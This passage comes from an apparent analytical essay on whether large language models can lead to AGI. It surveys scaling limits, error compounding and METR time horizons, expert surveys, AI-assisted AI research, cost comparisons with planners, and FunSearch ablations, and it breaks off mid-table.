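Ten times as much computation lowers the error by 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by 29%. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) treats these diminishing returns as a bottleneck. That conclusion is premature because the formula averages the error over every token. Most tokens in a proof are easy to predict and a few decide whether the proof works, so a small fall in the average could accompany a large gain in mathematics. But the formula doesn't guarantee such a gain.

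Scaling could also run out of inputs. One estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is that models will use up the available high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless considers a few more orders of magnitude of scaling possible in principle over the coming years.

Engineers could instead add parts around an LLM, such as lasting memory, programs that check its output, or other models. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* favours this approach. If it worked, a defender of premise 3 could say that the missing abilities had come from the added parts. That would be fair if the memory were a new invention, but less fair if it were an ordinary text file and the model had learned in training how to keep good notes, because much of the improvement would then come from the model.

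LLMs might also speed up the research that finds a different kind of system. They would then have helped to produce their replacement without developing into it, much as horses hauled materials for the early railways but locomotives didn't come from breeding better horses. Unlike the horses, the LLMs would also have done some of the design work.

The middle position, as defined earlier, only denies that scaling language models is enough to reach AGI. People often conclude from this that AGI must be a long way off, but they would also have to rule out reaching it soon by adding other parts to language models or by developing a successor to them.

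### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early machine translation researcher, thought AI researchers kept making a mistake he called the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later described it as the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in AI. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell (2021) revived the criticism in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, pointing out that people hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and later GPT-3 as first steps.

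History gives some support to this suspicion. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. A year later, Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Mitchell attributes the disappointments mainly to machines' lack of common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing and so never think to program.

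But climbing trees fails as a route to the moon because trees have a maximum height, and the analogy doesn't help us find out whether LLMs have a similar limit. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, yet it was a step towards the moon. An observer who compared only the heights would have wrongly favoured climbing trees.

Mitchell describes the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. The charge therefore fits Deep Blue, which was clearly narrow, better than it fits a model that gets points in nine of the ten Hendrycks domains. A failed prediction may also only have been early. Mitchell opens with the driverless cars that companies had promised for 2020. Waymo's cars now drive themselves on real roads, so the companies were wrong about the date but right that driverless cars would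 work.

### A different core algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more specific reason for premise 3. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated in a hundred million similar units. The design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design let humans learn farming, physics and rocketry, which our ancestors didn't need on the savannah.

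Improving LLMs takes companies enormous amounts of computation and of engineering for particular uses. Byrnes contrasts this with a person, who can work out how to operate a new remote-controlled robot in a few hours without anyone running a research project first. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects that LLMs will never pass this test, even with images, reinforcement learning or better surrounding software. He guesses that the right algorithm could reach human level after training on something like one gaming graphics card.

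If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a better learning algorithm than today's exists, but that doesn't mean LLMs will fail, just as the existence of birds didn't mean fixed-wing aircraft would fail. His point about engineering for each use is better evidence, since it suggests that LLMs learn new work inefficiently, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to what they can learn. Byrnes says that he isn't arguing for his claim that LLMs won't scale to superintelligence, and that he could be wrong.

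Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI requires a new paradigm, and asks how long that would take. In Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the expected wait grows with the time already elapsed. If the last comparable discovery was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

P = t / (t + a)

The transformer, the design behind LLMs, appeared nine years ago. That gives a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI requires a discovery as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of one within about five years.

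Those numbers depend on which past discovery is comparable, and people disagree about how big a change AGI requires. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the first neural networks in the 1950s, which would put the 25% point more than 20 years away, to the long written reasoning of 2024, which would put it eight months away. Alexander's argument that the next idea could be scaled up faster is sounder, because companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they already have the computers for the next idea. AGI could therefore be close even if Premise 3 is true.

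### Back to the age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an important figure in the rise of scaling. He now describes AI as having gone through an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. Sceptics often cite this as a sign that he has abandoned scaling.

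Even if scaling still works, a new idea becomes a comparatively cheap way to get the same gain as training runs grow more expensive. If a run costs $1 billion, the next tenfold increase costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. In Transformer's view, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a talk that he would bet on a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, the networks that language researchers used before. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, called this a concession that scaling won't lead to AGI. Altman's quoted words don't go that far, because someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that the present one will never lead to AGI. Marcus has a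 fairer point when he compares the talk with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI.

### Errors that compound

LeCun's doubts about LLMs and the physical world came up earlier, but he has also offered a mathematical argument. Because an LLM writes one token at a time, an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. If every step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never gets back on course, then the chance that all n steps succeed is

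P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

In practice, however, errors are often corrected. For example, when a test fails and an agent rewrites the faulty line, the mistake only delays the work. If the model, or a program that checks its work, finds and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate is 0.01%, and 1,000 steps succeed 90% of the time.

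Errors may not be independent either. Suppose that the model makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, but goes wrong on 1% of steps in the tenth, which is harder. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but the model completes 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. It fails almost every time on the hard tasks. Ordinary use also suggests that the error rate per token is tiny or that models recover from errors, because at 1% a token with no recovery, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would be right less than 2% of the time.

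METR's time horizons provide a more systematic test. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

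If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of a task, a horizon of h minutes implies a risk of 1 − 2^(−1/h) per minute. That is about 1.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at most 0.07% for Mythos Preview. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant risk fitted METR's earlier results fairly well. So errors may well compound much as LeCun described. His formula is correct, but it doesn't justify treating e as fixed. The error rate fell at least sixteenfold in little more than a year, while companies kept developing LLMs.

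The formula does explain why these systems are still unreliable on long jobs. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An employer who wants a year of dependable work would need a model with an error rate far lower than any METR has measured.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long. In March 2026 it fixed a modelling fault that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, so it doesn't show how long a model can work alone. Most of the tasks involve software and have results that a program can check, which makes mistakes easier to notice than in work such as negotiating a lease. The horizons are therefore good evidence that LLMs have overcome much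 of the compounding of errors in this kind of work, but weaker evidence about work where no test reveals mistakes.

### Those who think nothing essential is missing

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, reject premise 2. In a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, they argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence and so aren't missing any ability it requires.

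Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of artificial general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson, who summarized the article for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what passing the Turing test takes. When other researchers at the university ran that test in a 2025 trial, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The next level is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal and doctoral-level work in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that LLMs meet the first two levels and that hardly anyone meets the third.

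They answer most objections by saying that people aren't held to the same standard. Humans misremember things confidently, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. To the objection that LLMs learn slowly, they reply that someone who took ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who took one year. The two players are equally skilled, but Chollet uses much the same comparison to show that equally skilled systems can differ in intelligence. The example therefore works only for someone who already rejects his definition of intelligence.

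The philosophers who responded in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI, first measuring it by what humans can do, then calling it biased to include control of the body, which humans have. He says an alien who communicates only by radio might be very intelligent without having AGI by their original definition. The objection is sound, but a narrower initial definition would answer it, such as the Hendrycks scheme, which leaves out bodily skills.

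Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by performance at all. A big enough table that listed a good reply to every possible question would pass any written test without being intelligent. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table, since 100,000 tokens allow 10¹⁰⁰ possible questions of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But he only needs it to be conceivable. He adds that a shopper can reasonably judge fruit at a glance until she learns that someone is making convincing fakes. Likewise, an answer that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can be poor evidence in a machine built to imitate people.

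Maudlin is right that what we know about a system should affect how we interpret its answers. That is a reason to test models on unfamiliar problems, where imitation helps less. But when he says LLMs prove that a much smaller unintelligent system can give good answers, he assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His objection is also more about whether LLMs should be called intelligent than about whether they can do the work.

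Will Conner suggests that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only responded to questions, an argument Conner considers far too hasty. But agents built on LLMs already set intermediate goals, as the ticket-buying agent did, so Conner's requirement is a poor reason to call the gap between LLMs and general intelligence permanent.

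Another commenter, David Duffy, compares LLMs to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and says these people are still generally intelligent. As with patient H.M., that depends on whether the definition of general intelligence includes acquiring new abilities. If it doesn't, Chen and colleagues have a strong case against premise 2.

Company leaders more often admit that something is missing and expect present methods to supply it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would arrive within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He expects it to be uneven but to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His percentage has no unit, and Dreyfus's objection applies to it too, because the last 20% might be the part that scaling can't provide. In the same article,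 Marcus points out that scaling laws are observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and can stop holding. That is a reason to doubt Brockman's forecast, and equally to doubt anyone who is sure the trend will end.

The article also shows that whether AGI exists depends on the test. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By Byrnes's standard of founding and running a large company, that estimate implies that AGI doesn't exist.

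### What researchers expect

The most widely quoted survey result in this debate is that 76% of respondents to a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) contrasted this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AGI could come as early as 2026.

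The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of the people who chose AGI as a topic rather than of all 475.

The wording covers all current approaches, not just LLMs. Anyone who doubts that scaling all of them will work should also doubt that scaling LLMs alone will, so the result supports premise 3 on the scaling route. It is not evidence about added parts or a successor. The respondents answered by early 2025, before most of the rise in METR's horizons and before models matched specialized planning programs. In the same survey, 62% thought that a system would need to be at least half symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit rules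 and statements) to reach human-level reasoning. Later results make that opinion look doubtful, and the 76% might be lower now too.

Researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI. In another 2025 survey, 51% of respondents said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The question did not specify a date or method.

Newer surveys have mostly covered other questions. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. To count as AGI, an AI would have to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In November Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced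 systems. Researchers might favour this whether they expect AGI to come from LLMs, from a successor, or from neither, so the result doesn't help settle premise 3.

### LLMs as AI researchers

Altman expects to use AI to help look for his new architecture. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a more powerful version of itself, which then designs a still more powerful one (Field, 2026, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*). Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about this prospect and reports that AI companies increasingly make it a priority.

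Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that until 2025 the company's staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors, and that since then agents have written and edited whole files. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI also announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

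These figures come from companies that benefit from reporting impressive results, and they are easy to misread. A model that writes 80% of the code doesn't make research five times as fast. If programming took 40% of the researchers' time and became instantaneous, the other 60% would remain, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

Faster research also doesn't by itself create a self-sustaining loop of improvement. If a 10-point improvement in a model lets it contribute another 5 points, which let it contribute 2.5, and so on, the total gain levels off at 20 points. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

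There isn't much sign of that yet. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. These are only two cases, and newer models might do better, but the failures suggest that choosing what to try and recognizing a sound result are harder to automate than programming.

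A self-sustaining loop should also speed up overall progress. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the leading models have stayed close to that trend in 2026. AI's contribution may still be too small to show, or it may be offsetting the rising difficulty of each further gain. Even if an AI designs an experiment quickly, running it may also take weeks on thousands of chips, and *From AGI to ASI* warns that money and natural resources would have to grow along with the computation.

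Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the new algorithm only in the way that existing software and online libraries help now. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures suggest that this understates their help, since LLMs can already run experiments. But none of the published figures covers the discovery of a new kind of learning algorithm. Nearly all the work they count goes into improving LLMs, so for now AI-led research is mostly a faster way to scale LLMs and add parts around them.

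## The objection from cost

LLMs are very expensive to scale and also expensive to run. The weak form of the objection from cost is that an LLM is wasteful wherever a cheap specialized program does the same job. For example, a warehouse with a good planning program shouldn't pay for an LLM to plan how its pallets are stacked. The strong form is that needing a lot of data, energy or computation shows a lack of intelligence, because intelligence includes getting by on little of them. Only the strong form challenges claim A, that an LLM has some of the abilities that make up general intelligence, because the weak form is about how to build a system.

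### Four kinds of cost

Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over every later use. If a model costs $500 million to train and answers 500 billion requests, each request has to bring in a tenth of a cent to cover the training.

Companies usually charge developers by the token, but the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a job. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for an agent that fixes software bugs, using the model Kimi K3 at a low reasoning setting. About 90% of the tokens were cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less for when the agent resends it. The model's output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill. One output token cost about as much as 50 cached ones.

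The cost of a finished task also depends on how often the system succeeds. In the same study, the agent repaired one fault in 47% of runs when it had the raw problem report and a low reasoning setting. Either a higher setting or a better-organized description raised this to 99%. If a run costs 10 cents and works 47% of the time, each success costs about 21 cents, so it is worth paying up to twice as much for a run that almost always works.

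Finally, someone has to check the result. If an attempt costs a, a check costs v and a share s of attempts succeed, the average cost of an accepted result is

(a + v) / s

Suppose a bookkeeper needs two minutes, or $1 of her time, to check each entry. Suppose also that she catches every mistake and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. A model priced at 2 cents per attempt that is right half the time costs her $2.04 per correct entry, while one priced at 20 cents that is right 90% of the time costs her $1.33. The second model is cheaper to use despite its tenfold higher price, because most of the money goes on checking.

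### A planner and a reasoning model on the same problems

Stacking blocks makes for a clean comparison because a program can check any plan almost for free. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave 600 problems with three to five blocks to OpenAI's first reasoning models and to Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program:

| System | Solved | Average time | Cost per 100 problems |
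|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast Downward | 100% | 0.12 seconds | almost nothing |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 40.4 seconds | $42.12 |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 10.8 seconds | $3.69 |

The weak form of the objection held in this case. The better language model cost 42 cents a problem, took more than 300 times as long as the planner and still made mistakes.

The planner's figures leave out the cost of having someone describe the problem in a formal language. Suppose an engineer who charges $100 an hour takes eight hours to write and test a description, for $800. At 42 cents a problem, o1-preview would be cheaper for up to about 1,900 problems. A busy warehouse might pass that number in a week, but a family planning a house move has only one problem to solve. If the price of the model fell tenfold, the break-even point would rise to about 19,000. The 2024 test didn't include this cost because the planner and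 the model were both given the rules from the start. In ordinary use, the model may not avoid the cost entirely, because someone still has to tell it about constraints, such as a piano that won't fit in the lift.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview on 110 harder problems, with up to 20 blocks and at least 20 moves. Alone, the model solved 24% of them for $52.12. When a checking program sent its faulty plans back for correction, it solved 98% for $139.36, and the cost of each correct plan fell from $2.00 to $1.29. On Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the same arrangement raised the success rate from 13% to 44%, but it also raised the cost per solved puzzle from about $6.10 to $8.50.

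Without a checker, the user would also have to find out which plans work. When the researchers gave o1-preview 100 block problems that had no solution, it recognized 27 as unsolvable and wrote impossible plans for 54.

Two years later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues than the best single planner did. But the planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and usually finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues call this difference decisive for practical planning.

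The difference in price can be smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. Gemini could use at most 65,536 tokens of reasoning on a task, which would cost 79 cents at about $12 per million output tokens, Google's list price for that generation of models. A planner that runs for its full half hour on a rented core, at 5 cents an hour, costs 2.5 cents. These are rough upper limits, and most planning runs would cost much less. The planner is still the better buy wherever it works. But on the problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, the best overall planner solved 23 of 45 and Gemini solved 44. The planner's lower price is no advantage on the other 21 that Gemini solved, because the planner didn't solve them.

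### Falling prices and rising bills

Comparisons like these soon go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A later Epoch report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts this at four times the pace for DNA sequencing.

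The most quoted example shows a steeper fall in price than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in physics, chemistry and biology, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts this at a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At a thirteenfold fall per year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in that time.

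The decline in prices has also slowed. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article on the Epoch report, says prices fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. At those rates, the yearly decline went from about 75-fold to less than fivefold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that exam questions don't cover everything AI can do.

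The cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling, but the cost of the best available performance is rising. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. A given score became five to ten times cheaper each year, but the cost of running the leading models rose between three and 18 times a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. If last year's best result cost $100, the same result might cost $10 now, while this year's best might cost $300. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the transcript of a talk, describes the same two trends.

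Some people have also cited rising costs to argue that LLMs aren't a path to more general systems. In December 2023, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2023), complained that LLMs were getting "more and more expensive" and slower. He also pointed to their failure on simple stacking and graph-colouring problems, the latter of which require connected points to have different colours. Less than a year later, o1-mini solved 96% of a set of graph-colouring problems, of which GPT-4 had solved 16%.

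Howard was right about the cost of the leading models, which can't keep rising at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found. Even a threefold annual rise would turn a $1 task into a $243 task in five years, so developers can't rely for long on paying more per answer to reach AGI. But expensive abilities have quickly become cheap, which frees money for the next attempt.

It is less clear whether completed work in general is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for text and code models, adjusted for capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The 40% annual rate is far slower than Epoch's thirteenfold decline, partly because Epoch tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, which can fall in price much faster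 than the full range of models on sale, which Zhu tracks.

Zhu's August 2026 version also included a result for the price per completed task, but the November revision withdraws it. The revised estimates range from a fall of about 44% a year to a rise of 120%, depending on the method and period, and none rules out a change in the opposite direction. The main problem is that the data include only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest options. The index therefore doesn't support the claim that completed tasks are getting cheaper, but it doesn't refute Epoch's figures.

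### Smaller models and fewer calls

Developers can lower running costs by distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). In the basic method, the student gets the teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of only the right answer, and training reduces

error = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + … + qₙ ln pₙ)

where each q is the teacher's probability for a token and each p is the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives both 0.5, the error is 0.69. It reaches its minimum, 0.50, when the student also gives 0.8 and 0.2. A simpler method trains the student on answers that the teacher has written.

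In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using the simpler method to train small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on a competition mathematics exam, while R1, with 671 billion, scored 79.8%. The student takes up about a hundredth of the memory but still needs about a fifth of the computation per token, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters at a time. Distillation can thus reproduce a large part of an ability with much less memory and computation, but someone has to train the larger model first.

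A system can also save money by relying less on its LLM. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, o1-mini scored 94% on a set of calendar problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model, scored 97% for $2.48 when a checking program could send its answers back up to 50 times. The saving was small, but the checker also guaranteed that the answers it accepted were correct.

Another option is to have the LLM write one program for each kind of planning problem, such as delivering packages. The program then plans each new delivery without calling the model. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten kinds of problem in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*. If writing the delivery program costs $5 and it plans 100,000 deliveries, the LLM adds 0.005 cents to the cost of each.

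A mixed system might send 95% of its requests to a cheap program and the rest to an LLM at 42 cents each, for an average of about 2 cents. This works only if the system can detect which requests the cheap program can't handle. A route planner with no information about a street market will send a van into it without any warning. Small models can do some of this sorting, but each request they missort adds to the cost of errors.

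The time and money a model needs can limit what it can do as a component of a larger system. A driverless car that needs a decision within half a second can't use a model that takes 40 seconds, whatever the owner is willing to pay. A tight budget has a similar effect when a job needs many attempts. Defenders of LLMs sometimes reply that time and money don't limit what a system can do. That is true of the model considered alone, since a proof that cost $1,000 is no less correct for it.

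The weak form of the objection therefore holds for frequent, well-defined jobs that a cheap program can do. Engineers have a good reason to keep an LLM out of those jobs, but not out of the whole system, because without it they would have to pay a specialist each time a new kind of problem came up.

### Whether intelligence includes economy

The most striking cost comparison in favour of the strong form comes from ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 a task for a version of o3 in late 2024. Chollet wrote at the time that ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task. This version of o3 scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which looks more like brute force than insight.

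But o3 also scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $20 a task, so most of its score didn't depend on the enormous bill. By early 2026, ARC Prize listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% for 52 cents a task. These prices don't show how intelligent a person or a model is. If $3,000 proved that a model lacked intelligence, 52 cents would prove that one had more of it than people do. The $5 covers a person's time but not her upbringing and schooling, and the 52 cents covers running the model but not training it, possibly on many similar puzzles. Both figures also depend on wages, chip prices and profit margins, which have nothing to do with how anyone solves a puzzle.

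Energy is a fairer measure than money, but people don't always use less of it than models do. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write a decent reply. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train Gemini and to run the rest of the person's body and their computer. Long reasoning can also use many times more energy than the median request.

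Training a language model appears to take far more energy than a human brain uses while growing up. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. That is about as much as 370 brains use in their first 20 years, and later models have needed far more. But a single trained model can serve millions of people.

These figures would not measure intelligence even if they were complete. If a company moves a model to chips that use half the electricity, the model gives the same answers and is no more intelligent than before.

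The amount of computation is more relevant, because it can show how a system found its answer. A thief who opens a four-digit lock by working out the owner's birthday shows more intelligence than one who tries all 10,000 combinations. Definitions of intelligence still differ on whether to count computation. Legg and Hutter's measure leaves it out, and their highest-scoring agent, AIXI, would need an unlimited amount.

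The strong form of the objection is most convincing when applied to training data. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that a language model trains on far more words than a child hears, and argues that a system that learns so inefficiently can't be generally intelligent. The obvious reply is that people start with a kind of training in their genes. The essay answers that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, while even a small language model takes up around 12 gigabytes, and that the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Whatever people inherit must also work for every human language. The essay concludes that people probably inherit a way of learning rather than a store of language.

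That is plausible, but the size of the genome limits only how much information evolution could pass on, not how much trial and error it took to find that information. A child inherits the results of that search, whereas a network has to learn in training whatever its designers didn't know how to build in.

The essay also claims, too strongly, that the technology behind LLMs is fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from mere millions of words. In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries have done well on tests of English grammar. But these models contain very little knowledge compared with a commercial one, so the gap between people and LLMs remains large for everything beyond grammar.

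The objection is also weaker for learning that happens after training. With a harness that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as the human standard. It was not learning each game from millions of examples, although it may have practised on similar games and wouldn't keep what it learned in its parameters.

The strong form of the objection therefore fails for money and energy, and for data it holds only as a claim about how LLMs acquire their abilities. Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, so by that definition needing so much data is a real deficiency in intelligence. The Hendrycks scheme gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics regardless of how much data it was trained on.

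## The objection from interchangeability

Many programming agents let the user choose the language model from a menu, and for everyday jobs the choice often makes little difference. This suggests another objection to the claim that an LLM is the source of a system's generality. If engineers can replace a part without changing what the system can do, the system's generality doesn't come from that part. For example, a laptop's abilities don't come from its charger, because it runs the same programs on another maker's charger.

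Exchanging an LLM can mean replacing it with another LLM or with something of a different kind, such as a database, a planning program or a person. There is good evidence that LLMs can often replace one another, but the objection requires evidence that something else can replace all of them.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Some of the best evidence comes from systems that use LLMs to make mathematical discoveries, because their developers published what happened when they changed or removed the LLM. Researchers call such tests ablations.

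Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They tried it on the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible without any three forming a line. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if their values in every coordinate are all the same or all different. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line, but no three of the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) do. Four is the maximum for two coordinates. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points to choose from, and nobody knows the maximum.

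FunSearch looks for a program that produces a large set:

1. People write a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They leave open only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first treats all points alike.
2. The software picks two earlier versions of this function from a database, favouring those with high scores. It shows them to the LLM, worse one first, followed by the opening line of a third version. The LLM writes the rest.
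3. An evaluator runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid results.
4. The software stores the others in the database, which it divides into separate populations called islands so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. From time to time it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island.

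The LLM's parameters never change. After around a million repetitions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points with eight coordinates each, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), uses the same loop but can rewrite whole files of code instead of one short function. The LLM gets several earlier programs, their scores and any background people provide, and returns edits. A small, fast Gemini model suggests most of the edits, and a larger one suggests fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

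### One language model for another

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on a related problem, in which a complete solution has 3,003 members. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives these results for five runs of each version:

| Version | Runs that found the complete solution |
|---|---:|
| Codey (Google's LLM for programming), full system | 2 |
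| Codey, shown one earlier program instead of two | 1 |
| Codey, with a single island | 0 |
| Codey, always given the original prompt | 0 |
| Codey, without the fixed program around the function | 0 |
| StarCoder (an open LLM), full system | 0 |
| Random changes instead of an LLM, full system | 0 |

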